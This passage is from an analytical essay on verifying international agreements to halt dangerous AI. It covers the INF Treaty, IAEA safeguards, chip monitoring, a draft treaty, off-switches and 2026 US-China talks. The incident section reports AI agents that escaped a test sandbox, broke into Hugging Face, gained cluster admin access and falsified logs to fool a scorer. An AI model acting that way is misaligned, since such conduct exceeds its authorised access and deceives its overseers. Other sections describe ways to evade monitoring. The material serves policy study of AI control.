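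NATO's threat probably helped, since it gave the Soviet Union something to gain by disarming. But the treaty came four years after the first deployments, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, so the threat can't fully explain the treaty.

Inspections had been a serious obstacle. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed visits anywhere at any time. American officials later concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the second round succeeded because the Americans designed a narrower system. Inspectors would watch one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Americans accepted this system knowing that the Soviets could hide some violations from it. Soviet leaders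 decided that their generals objected to inspection more to conceal incompetence than to protect military power.

The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) sets out how each side had to destroy its missiles. The details varied by type, but the usual procedure was this:

1. The owner took out the nuclear warhead and the guidance system, which it did not have to destroy.
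2. Its crews burned or blew up the missile's stages and crushed the front section. They cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise.
3. They cut up the launchers at points that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt them together again.
4. The owner's representative and the leader of the other side's inspection team confirmed the destruction in writing.

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The cover photograph of Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, shows an American navy captain and a Soviet colonel signing the report on the last of 654 SS-20s.

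The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both ended with none. A and B may likewise find it easier to agree on a common end point than on equal cuts.

The treaty also required the missiles to be destroyed but let the parties keep the warheads, much as A and B might destroy chips and keep the weights. That was tolerable in 1987 because a warhead is hard to use without a missile, and inspectors could watch the factory that might build new missiles. But B could run the weights on any other suitable set of chips, and it could already have plenty.

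### How the limits ended

The INF inspections ran for 13 years, until 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. Neither side still had the right to send inspectors, who might have settled the matter. The State Department raised the issue in five successive annual reports, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the United States gave notice in February 2019 and left that August, and Russia then declared that the treaty was no longer in effect. The ABM Treaty had already ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

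Both treaties allowed a party to leave on six months' notice. That is short in nuclear affairs, but it is nearly as long as the estimated gap between the leading American and Chinese AI systems.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was New START, signed in 2010, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that this left the two arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades, with no active negotiations on new ones.

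Russia offered to observe the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but said it got no answer. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. In October he said he was willing to discuss denuclearization with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reported in November for the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the three leaders had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but even if the report is accurate, such a statement does not limit any weapons.

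An AI agreement would therefore have to start at a bad time for arms control. Arms control's record is still better than it looks in 2026, because either side could replace the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty only by starting over and building new ones.

### Two yardsticks for inspectors

Unlike the INF inspectors, the IAEA, which inspected Osirak, checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to bombs. It can't watch everything all the time, so it uses two criteria to decide what to look for and how often.

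The first is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives this definition, which allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

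The second yardstick is timely detection. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month if the material, such as separated plutonium, could go into a bomb with little further work. The goal is three months for similar material in spent fuel, which a state would have to process first, and one year for material such as low-enriched uranium. These goals determine how often inspectors visit, because a state that takes plutonium the day after a monthly inspection has at most a month before the next one.

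The agency bases the goals on how much time a cheater needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's reasoning that detection should take about as long as converting the material into bomb parts. The agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else, so it counts the time from when the material goes missing. It may accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

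Critics have long doubted that the agency can meet these goals at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. If a plant processes 800 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure the flow only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb. Detecting a diversion within a month does not help unless other governments can act in time.

### Comparing missiles, plutonium and AI

| | INF missiles | Plutonium | Frontier AI |
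|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Large, distinct missiles | Weight, with some measurement error | Chips and data centres, but not ideas or hidden weights |
| Copying | Requires a factory | Requires a reactor and a separation plant | Quick and cheap for weights, and the original stays in place |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Reactor fuel | Most of the market |
| Speed of change | New types take years | The amount needed for a bomb changes little | New models and methods appear within months |
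| Owners | Armed forces | Governments and regulated companies | Mostly private companies |
| What an inspector would learn | Missile designs and factory methods | Plant operations | Training methods, spare capacity and possibly military work |

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, considers it a mistake to apply arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons to AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over the inputs to it. This objection is strong against a treaty that counted AI models, but weaker against one that counted chips, which are also an input and come from only a few factories.

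Copying is a harder problem because it leaves nothing missing. After a theft of plutonium, the amount left no longer matches the records, but records can't reveal a hidden copy of a model's weights. Coe and Vaynman's paper suggests that a complete ban would make this problem worse. They argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters more when the other side has none. If A and B each kept a weaker system that could help defend them, a hidden copy of a stronger one might be less decisive, though they would be disabling less.

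When a technology has civilian uses, a ban that is easy to verify may also harm the economy. Coe and Vaynman remark that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban without entering factories, but the economic loss would have been enormous. A ban on all large data centres could likewise be checked from outside, but it would have the same economic drawback. Verification also depends on which activity an agreement covers. Producing nuclear bomb material is easier to monitor than assembling bombs, because production needs a few large plants, whereas a state could assemble bombs quickly at any of many military bases. Training a frontier model resembles producing the material, and modifying a finished model resembles assembling the bombs.

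Rapid change in AI undermines both IAEA yardsticks. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips and 90 days. A state that hid 10,000 chips would need 900 days, so one inspection a year would probably catch it. But if better methods cut the computing required by two thirds every year, a training run started on the same hidden chips a year later would take 300 days, and one started the year after that would take 100. Inspectors would have to come more often or look for smaller stocks of chips. An AI agreement therefore needs a way to revise its threshold, and both sides would argue over each revision. Daley points out that some models also gain new abilities by doing more computing when they answer a question, without a new training run.

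Private ownership complicates enforcement. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Companies would also have to carry out much of an agreement they had not negotiated. But private ownership might make inspection safer. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a commercial site with no role in national security has few military secrets to expose. A's threats of sabotage could undermine the agreement they were meant to bring about if they made B move its project to a military base. Inspectors there would see much more that B wanted to hide, so B would be more likely to refuse them.

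What an inspector would learn depends on how closely forbidden and permitted work are mixed. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places data centres in between. They are big, use a lot of power and are visible to outsiders, but one cluster of chips may serve shoppers in the morning and an intelligence agency at night.

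### Whether better monitoring would help

Coe and Vaynman are fairly hopeful about technology. They suspect that satellites and electronic surveillance help explain why states made more arms agreements in the late twentieth century than before. They also suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt that the inspectors would stay neutral.

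Daley thinks this account is incomplete. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computing and let monitors check the declarations. Each would gain warning of the other's progress, and neither would have to stop. Better analysis would help the monitors find undeclared runs, but it would also let them infer more from the data they received. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how fast a country could mobilize its chips. The monitored state also has to consider future methods of analysis, because its rival can store the data.

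He fears a loop in which B restricts access to guard against spying, A becomes less certain that B is complying, and the agreement's opponents in A use the uncertainty to demand even more access. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the access A needs and the access B can safely give.

The effect probably depends on where the data come from. A can collect data from its own satellites even if B signs nothing, so B loses nothing extra there by signing. Daley's worry applies to the data that B hands over, and to what A can deduce by combining them with what else it knows. That is a reason to rely on outside observation where possible, but it will not be enough, because satellite images can show a data centre but not what is running inside.

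The INF negotiations are evidence that governments can escape such a loop. In the second round, the Americans simultaneously asked for less access, designed a sensor that revealed less, and tolerated more uncertainty. Daley's main recommendation, which has the same aim, is to build monitoring systems that show whether a state is complying without revealing anything else, and that let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. He also argues largely from the nuclear case, as no state has yet tried to monitor another's training runs under an agreement.

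Daley also suggests that both sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, and negotiators later built its ideas into the verification system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. But the work took two decades, and he accepts that AI negotiators would need much shorter rounds.

Daley stresses that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. But verification can become easier when such an interest grows. In the earlier example with fast arming, A had to detect 63 per cent of attempts, which was more than B could safely allow. Suppose B's engineers convince its government that a secret AI project might well escape control, and the expected gain from cheating falls from 100 to 60. A then has to detect only 26 per cent of attempts, and an agreement becomes possible without any improvement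 in inspection.

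## Whether a dangerous system can be detected, disabled and kept off

In that last example, A has to detect only 26 per cent of secret attempts. Whether it could detect even that share of secret AI projects depends on what outsiders can observe of them. A also has to be able to tell whether B has complied. Otherwise A won't know when to lift the pressure, and B gains little by complying. Afterwards, A needs a way to know the system is still off.

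### What A can see from outside

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, which is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can hide a site of that size from satellites, but finding out what happens inside is much harder.

| Source | What it can show A | What it misses |
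|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and construction work | What the chips are doing, and small or disguised sites |
| Electricity use | Whether a site is running, and its rough size | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Chip sales and shipping records | How many chips a country has bought | Smuggled chips, and where the others went after delivery |
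| Spies, intercepted messages and whistleblowers | The purpose and methods of a project | Whatever B's security services manage to protect or falsify |
| Published models | What B's companies could do some months ago | Systems that B keeps to itself |

If Colossus 2 contained only H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and each drew about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, it would hold roughly 675,000 of them. At 10^15 useful calculations a second each, 1 per cent of those chips could do 10^24 calculations in under two days. One draft treaty, described below, would ban any training run larger than that. Running those chips would take 1 per cent of the site's electricity, which from outside would look like an ordinary change in customer demand.

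B could also split a run between several sites so that no single building stood out, though this would slow the run down. Better algorithms make detection even harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. Satellite images would not reveal another invention like that.

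Chip records help, but they have to be almost complete. If B owns 10 million chips and A can account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 could carry out a run a hundred times larger than the treaty limit in less than 12 days. Scher and his co-authors therefore argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. However, 100,000 chips in one place would draw about 140 megawatts, so power monitoring might find chips that are missing from the records.

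The main reason for some optimism about detection is that several methods can be used together. Four methods that each had only a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project would together expose it 76 per cent of the time if they failed independently. They probably wouldn't, since a state that disguises a building will also falsify its records.

In his AI Frontiers article, Arnold suggests that China may find it easier for now to monitor American AI development than the United States does to monitor China's, because American laboratories have lax security while the leading Chinese firms work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. The United States learns something from the models that Chinese firms publish, but it may still need formal inspections more than China does, and Beijing could demand concessions in return for agreeing to them.

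### What the developer itself can miss

A developer can see far more of its own systems than any foreign government can, but it may still notice trouble late. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to pass the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter account OpenAI published with it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

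| Date | What happened | Relative to first containment |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | About eight weeks before |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders trace odd activity to a hacking test and advise that they need not stop it | 23 days before |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI makes partial repairs, and it resumes testing two days later | 15 days before |
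| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet | 12 days before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 4 days before |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and starts containing them | – |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with that family of models and locked up the weights | 3 days after |
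| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another saved version from the same family | 9 days after |

The agents took about three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took 12 days to start containing them, even though it had warnings. On 27 June the responders found the right test but let it run. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

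Hugging Face also announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a company in A and the developer a company in B, B's government could have denied any involvement in good faith, and A might have taken the denial for a lie.

The last line of the table matters most for a demand to disable a system. OpenAI owned the computers, wanted the model off and had no reason to hide anything, yet it found another version running after staff had reported turning the model off. A state that told its rival it had disabled a system could easily make the same honest mistake, and the rival would probably call it cheating.

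The incident also shows how hard it is to reconstruct events afterwards. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record to try to fool the test's automatic scorer. Treaty inspectors who relied on an AI system's own logs would have the same problem, and would need a separate record that the system couldn't access.

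OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from what they published, though METR says it flagged any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators did not check how OpenAI had responded, so the containment dates are the company's own unverified claims. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test, and it says the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. But these agents were trying to beat a scoring system and were not trying to avoid shutdown. One that did would presumably be harder to contain.

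### Which acts A can confirm

Suppose A has found B's system and B agrees to disable it. How much A can confirm depends on which of the acts described at the start A has asked for.

| What B does | What A can see from outside | What inspectors on site can confirm | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses a training run | Very little, as the site may be busy with other work | These chips have stopped training | Whether the run continues elsewhere |
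| Withdraws a model from use | Customers can no longer reach it | This site no longer runs it | Private use at other sites |
| Seals or deletes the weights | Nothing | B has locked or erased this file | Other copies |
| Shuts a data centre | Power use and waste heat have dropped | The equipment is off | Other data centres |
| Destroys the chips | Perhaps some damage to the building | The number and type of chips destroyed | Chips that B never declared |

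A may most want B to delete the weights, but deletion is the hardest step to prove. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch B erase a file, but B would also erase that file if it had hidden a copy, so A learns nothing about whether other copies exist. A search helps only slightly. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has hidden a copy, and a search would find a hidden copy 30 per cent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers A's estimate to 15 per cent.

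B can't solve this by being honest, because it can prove that it has a copy by producing it but can't prove that it has none. OpenAI says it moved the saved versions of its model into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, which is about as much as any owner can do. An outsider would still have to take OpenAI's word that the list of locations was complete.

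This is why compute is the usual target. Chips, unlike weights, can't be copied. Only a few companies make advanced chips, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and running many of them takes a building and a power supply that A can find. Controlling chips can make the weights much less useful, though it doesn't prove that they are gone.

The protection is weaker against running a model than against training one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, whereas one copy of a finished model may run on a dozen or so. Scher and his co-authors therefore want governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, an agreement would also have to control the everyday use of chips, which would be far more intrusive.

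### If the system has already spread

All of this assumes that the system is still on computers that B controls. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could carry out quickly and alone against a catastrophically dangerous AI that had spread around the world, and finds none of them reliable.

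- Nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere would send out pulses that can damage electronics. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings shield what is inside them, large computing facilities perhaps especially. The damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike.
- A global shutdown of the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. It would also cut off essential services, and the network has so many alternative routes that the shutdown would probably be incomplete.
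- Specialized AI programs could hunt the rogue system. These are speculative, might not work against a sophisticated opponent, and could themselves get out of control.

Under Vermeer's rough assumptions, it would take about 150 nuclear explosions to expose even a tenth of the world's land to strong electromagnetic pulses. He concludes that states need to plan together before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one.

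The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore don't apply to a system still confined to a few known buildings. B can switch off such a system, though it would lose some work. Once the system has spread, the remaining options could start the war that A was trying to avoid.

### A draft agreement for keeping systems off

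The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is probably the most detailed published plan for keeping dangerous AI switched off. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would govern the agreement through an executive council, and each could carry out checks both alone and jointly.

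The agreement would limit training by the total number of calculations in a run.

| Size of training run (calculations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval and under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The agreement's upper limit is low enough that it would have banned training DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations and was already public when the draft came out in November 2025. Companies could still use existing models. Scher and his co-authors chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they call their figures guesses.

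For verification, intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones, and at first they would need continuous physical access.

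The 16-chip limit works well against training. At 10^15 calculations a second each, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 calculations. But if someone linked 100 such groups in different places, even at a tenth of their normal efficiency, they would get there in about 72 days. The limit does little to stop someone from running a stolen or hidden model, because sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the trillion-parameter model mentioned earlier. One copy is much less dangerous than the thousands that a large data centre could run, but it would still be a violation, and inspectors might never find it.

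Progress in algorithms would erode the limits, so the agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think this one is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. This is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because researchers can develop ideas without a dedicated building, and a government that wanted to cheat could give its best people cover stories.

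Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but that delay could make it inadequate. If the trend in algorithms has held in the year since, a run of 10^24 calculations now achieves what would then have taken 3 × 10^24, which is not far below R1's total.

Published weights also make it harder to keep a dangerous system off. DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was about eight months behind in the April estimate, usually lets anyone download its models. If that lag persists, a system equivalent to the one B switches off could be online within a year. After the July incident, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. An agreement to disable one system would also have to cover models published later, or its effect would not last.

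The draft agreement leaves the chips in existence, so a state that openly abandoned it could resume training quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. The coalition would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project, which raises all the problems of coercion again. Scher and his co-authors also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist.

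### Licences built into chips

Inspectors can't check every chip in person for decades, so several proposals would build the control into the hardware. Under chip-based licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid digital licence, which might cover a set period or a set number of calculations. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since someone can deliver the licence by hand.

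A can stop a licensed data centre just by withholding its signature, whereas it would have to attack an ordinary one or persuade B to act. Withholding a signature is closer to the promises and threats that Schelling thought credible, because it doesn't require A to do anything frightening.

If licences lasted 30 days, a system that turned dangerous at a random moment would run for another 15 days on average before its licence expired, whereas the agents in July needed only about three days to break into another company. Licences of a few hours would stop a system sooner, but a broken cable or a diplomatic quarrel could switch off half a country's AI by accident. Licensing therefore looks better suited to keeping a system off than to stopping one in an emergency.

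B would also have the chips in its own buildings, with skilled engineers and years to defeat the lock. Remote attestation, in which a chip reports to a distant inspector what it is running, has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues say it is at an early stage, and that owners could evade it by declining to update their chips if nobody knew where the chips were. Inspections could be less frequent with licences, but would still be needed.

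### Who can press the switch

A and B could build a device that serves as a joint off-switch in emergencies. They would have to decide whether either of them could use it alone. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI on demand, and they list its basic features as open research questions.

If a chip needs a licence signed by both states to keep running, either state can stop it by refusing to sign, but if one signature is enough, both must refuse. Suppose each state independently recognizes a real emergency 80 per cent of the time and has a 5 per cent chance each year of raising a false alarm.

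| Design | Halts in a real emergency | Chance of a false halt each year |
|---|---|---|
| Either state can halt | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 0.25% |

If a real emergency has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, letting either state halt the chips is better when a missed emergency would be more than about 30 times as bad as a halt. Nearly everyone who fears losing control of AI would put the ratio much higher, but they might still disagree about how bad a halt would be. At the 2025 price, 675,000 H100s would be worth about $21 billion. If they last five years, each idle day at that one site wastes about $12 million, which is tolerable. But a halt that also stopped the AI that hospitals, banks or air defences had come to rely on could itself be a disaster.

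The two designs could be combined. Either state could order a short pause, say 48 hours, that covered only training and internal research, while a longer or wider halt would need both states to agree. The pause would give engineers from both countries time to look at the evidence. Having the switch would not guarantee that anyone used it. On 27 June OpenAI could have stopped its test without any foreign government's permission, but its staff decided not to.

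A state could also abuse the switch. It might order a pause just before its rival finished an important model, or during a military crisis. Applying every halt to both sides would help deter this, because the state that ordered one would have to stop its own work too. But this wouldn't work if that state had a secret project on chips the switch didn't reach. A state that was behind could then repeatedly freeze the leader while its own secret project caught up. Limiting each state to a few unilateral pauses a year would reduce the damage, but a state might use up its last one on a false alarm.

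A third party could cause more trouble than either state. Whoever stole the means of halting one country's chips could damage much of that country's economy, and the country would suspect its rival first if it suddenly lost its AI. An AI system could also interfere. On 19 July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so a switch that relied on software inside the data centre might fail against the system it was meant to stop. A circuit breaker that a person has to pull is slower and cruder, but an AI has fewer ways to tamper with it.

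### What is available now

| Status | Tools |
|---|---|
| In use today | Satellite images, power monitoring, export controls, chip sales records, power cuts |
| In use for other weapons | Resident inspectors, seals, surprise inspections |
| In early development | Remote attestation, tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips |
| Proposed | Chip licences that two states must renew, joint off-switches, the draft agreement |
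| Speculative | AI programs that hunt a rogue AI |

If A had to make its demand this year, it could use only the first two rows of the table. The demand it could check best would be for B to cut the power to particular buildings and let inspectors in to stay. A could confirm most of that within days. It would have to accept that B might have a copy of the weights, and rely on watching for any other place with enough chips to make serious use of them. B would have to let a rival's inspectors stay beside its most valuable machines, a larger concession than the seven short visits a year that Khrushchev refused in 1963.

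## What governments have done, and what crisis exercises show

The United States and China are far from letting each other's inspectors live beside their data centres. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and the results they made public were a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and a shared wish to keep humans in charge. None of these requires either country to pause or disable an AI system, or to open one to inspection. One government may have demanded more in private, and if the other quietly complied, outsiders would probably not know.

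### Three summits and an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) claims that the dialogue produced nothing because there was no leverage. One fruitless meeting can't establish that this was the reason, since the two governments may not have thought the subject urgent.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Atkinson (2026) noted in *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* that neither side had officially announced a concrete agreement when Trump left. The two leaders did tell their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

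The United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents when they met again in Washington in September. The two governments announced this a day apart, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The table adds what each side said after the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
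|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI does not carry out major military actions on its own | The two countries coordinate to keep AI under human control |

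Trump's officials use "superintelligence," or SI, for AI in general, because he dislikes the usual name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. This could cause trouble in a crisis, because a demand to halt "SI" might refer to one research project or to every chatbot in the country.

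The American account of the November meeting comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Xi's remarks, as reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), are broader and don't mention the military. Neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping such a promise, because satellites can't photograph the procedures and software that determine whether a person approves an attack.

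It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents discussed AI there, and either government could count that as the exchange. But their formal meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan, so they can't have discussed model testing in much depth. The Brazilian magazine Veja reported at the time that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

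The channel would be most useful in a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face, if the victim had been Chinese. Washington could tell Beijing that a company's runaway agents, not the American military, were responsible. But it could pass on only what the company knew, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after it ended. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would need a way to check the explanation.

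The two leaders differ more in what they say to other countries. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else that would control or stifle AI, though he said it had some bad elements that needed careful handling (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Xi calls for international cooperation and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. That proposal might win China goodwill, but it would also spread model weights that nobody could recall.

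Trump's position matters more here because the United States is ahead. A state that feared a decisive strategic advantage would have to make its demand to Washington. Trump has said publicly that he would refuse, so conceding later would embarrass him more.

Trump also told Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Any assurance this offers lasts only while both are in office, and Trump has two years left. His control at home has already weakened, because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told the Singapore broadcaster CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

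### Talk of bombing data centres

A think tank has been much blunter than either government. *Superpowers and AGI*, whose lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration, imagines that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what the United States might do if China got there first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's list of options, which escalate in much the same way as those in MAIM. The state that is behind could sabotage the other's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." The report calls the last option, missiles and bombs, the most dangerous.

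CNAS's published summary is calmer than the headlines. It says that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, and that trying to turn the technology into power could sometimes prove unworkable. None of its nine recommendations calls for a strike. They include simulating a crisis in which Washington has to decide whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project, preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. Stokes had argued for talks on military AI in an article that May (Stokes and Remler, 2026), partly because Washington would look responsible even if China walked out.

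Stokes also said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to the Chinese-language site Chinesepress.com, which was following a report in the South China Morning Post. A government that considers a strike at all should start by working this out, since hitting the wrong building would be a catastrophe. But a Chinese reader may see a search for evidence to justify an attack as the first stage of planning one. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might one day use them.

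The reply in Global Times called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism. It treated the report as close to official thinking because one of CNAS's founders later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, and it warned that the ideas could become policy through the "revolving door". It also described the report as the latest stage of an American effort to contain Chinese technology. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if anyone could label a country's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat.

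One newspaper can't show what Chinese leaders think, and Global Times is known for its combative tone. Still, its complaint is a serious one, because if A can decide for itself which of B's buildings are dangerous, B can't be sure that giving up one project will protect the others. The editorial also doesn't discuss whether AGI might be dangerous to China. A reader who sees the argument as containment probably won't consider that technical question, and one would expect B to react the same way to a warning that comes with a threat.

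Chinesepress.com pointed out that a think-tank report is not a decision of the American government, but said the discussion still poisons the atmosphere. A's officials can't stop independent researchers from publishing such ideas, and probably shouldn't, but they could say plainly that the ideas are not policy.

### What chips and minerals have bought

The United States and China have put pressure on each other through trade. The United States has mainly used export controls on advanced AI chips, which it tightened sharply in October 2022. China has mainly used export controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) and other minerals.

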